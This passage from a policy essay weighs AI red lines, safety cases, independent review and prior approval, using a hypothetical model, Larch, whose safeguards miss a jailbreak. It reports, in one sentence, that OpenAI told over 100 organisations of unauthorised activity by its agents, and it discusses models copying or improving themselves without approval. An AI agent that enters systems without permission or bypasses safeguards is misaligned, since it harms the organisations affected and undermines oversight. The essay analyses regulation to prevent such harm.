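A fixed prohibition, often called a red line, leaves a company nothing to argue about once a model has crossed it. The EU's AI Act already bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, however well a company documents them. Campaigners want similar limits on the most dangerous abilities and behaviour. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent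 people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026.

Such limits would correct what critics most dislike about today's frameworks, which is that a company can always decide that its safeguards are now good enough or that rivals are just as dangerous. But their effect would depend on the wording. The Beijing proposal would allow self-improvement with human approval, and if a company's own executives could give that approval, the proposal would restrain the company little more than a framework does.

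A ban on an ability is likely to rule out useful models too, because a model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus can probably also help a student working on a vaccine. A ban on conduct avoids this problem, but a regulator can usually enforce it only after something has gone wrong. Singh reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A rule that no AI system may enter a computer without permission would not have helped those organisations unless it also required OpenAI to contain the agents beforehand.

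Red lines would also need outside testing even more than ordinary thresholds do, because a company that stood to lose a model worth billions of dollars would have a stronger incentive not to report that the model had crossed a red line.

### Larch under five sets of rules

Suppose Halden has rebuilt Larch's safeguards. In its own tests, they let through one attempt in 200, down from one in ten. On the earlier assumptions about attackers, this would lower the added risk of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people from 1 in 6,700 a year to about 1 in 133,000. That is within the limit of 1 in 100,000 derived from the British criterion for industrial accidents. But Halden's staff have missed a jailbreak that gets one attempt in ten through, so the real risk is still fifteen times the limit.

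| Rule | While the jailbreak works | After Halden fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold and disclosure | Halden publishes its mistaken estimate and releases Larch | Halden may release Larch |
| Safety case, approved by Halden's managers | Released, unless the managers ask what the tests could have missed | Halden may release Larch |
| Independent reviewers without a veto | Reviewers may find the jailbreak, but Halden decides what to do | Halden may release Larch |
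| Prior approval, with the authority's own tests | Refused, if the authority finds the jailbreak | Approved, if the risk is within the limit |
| Ban on models that can guide a novice to a pathogen | Refused | Refused |

In this example, Halden's staff follow a threshold-and-disclosure scheme: they test the safeguards, add up the risk and honestly publish a mistaken estimate. A safety case might catch the mistake if a manager asked how the staff knew that no other jailbreak existed. An outsider would probably ask that question more readily than staff who had spent months on the new safeguards.

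Independent reviewers make it more likely somebody will find the jailbreak. If they find it a month before the launch, Halden will probably fix it, because ignoring a specific warning would be embarrassing and could help victims prove negligence. If they find it the day before, after Halden has promised Larch to its largest customers, the company might release the model anyway and promise a fix within weeks. An authority with the power to refuse the release would be most valuable in that situation.

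Once Halden fixes the flaw, only the ban still prevents the release. Whether that is a strength or a mistake depends on how likely Larch is to have another jailbreak. The ban would also stop Halden from selling Larch to a vetted vaccine laboratory, a sale that an authority could allow. Halden's best option under a ban would be to remove the dangerous knowledge from Larch and show that nobody could easily restore it.

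### Rivals, large firms and defenders

A national authority can require foreign developers to get approval before selling in its country, so domestic companies need not be at a disadvantage in their home market. But it cannot stop people abroad from using a model it refused, or people at home from downloading published weights. Refusing Larch would prevent fewer attacks if equally dangerous models were easy to get elsewhere. That somewhat weakens the case for a national rule, but it is a strong reason for an international agreement. In December 2026, Wiblin was still discussing an AI treaty with China as something the United States might want to pursue one day.

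Large companies could also turn an approval scheme to their advantage. If every application needed a thousand pages of evidence, OpenAI could afford it more easily than a new competitor. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Huijts thinks competition law may leave room for common safety standards, as long as companies do not use them to keep rivals out. Exempting less capable models would spare most small firms, but the largest companies could still write standards that they already meet. Mowshowitz welcomes the new body, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he argues that even the best current practice, which he takes to be roughly Anthropic's, is "still woefully inadequate".

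Delaying a release can also cause harm. If Larch would save 500 lives a year through medical research, as in the earlier example, a 30-day review would lead to about 41 deaths. In cybersecurity, a late release could leave defenders without a tool for finding flaws that attackers are already using. Approval with conditions would avoid much of this harm, because an authority could quickly let hospitals, vaccine laboratories or security teams use a model while it continued to assess the public version. OpenAI did something similar when it gave a small group of testers fuller access to Astra's cyber abilities. A ban on the ability itself would rule out such restricted access, which is a good reason to keep bans for dangers where even that would be too risky.

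### When official approval makes things worse

Suppose the authority has no testers of its own, and it reads Halden's documents, finds them complete and approves Larch based on the estimate of 1 in 133,000. The public would be in as much danger as under the disclosure scheme, but Halden could advertise that the government had approved its model. Hospitals might buy Larch without checking it themselves, and victims might find it harder to persuade a court that Halden had been careless.

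A regulator that relies on the developer's staff and tests can legitimise a dangerous product more effectively than the developer could alone. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after delegating much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The aircraft had software that could repeatedly push its nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, most of whom had no reason to doubt the certificate.

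Approval would have to rest on tests that the authority chose or ran itself, and on a published standard that a model could fail. Giving more than one authority the power to block a model would also help. After the second 737 MAX crash, regulators in China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before US regulators did.
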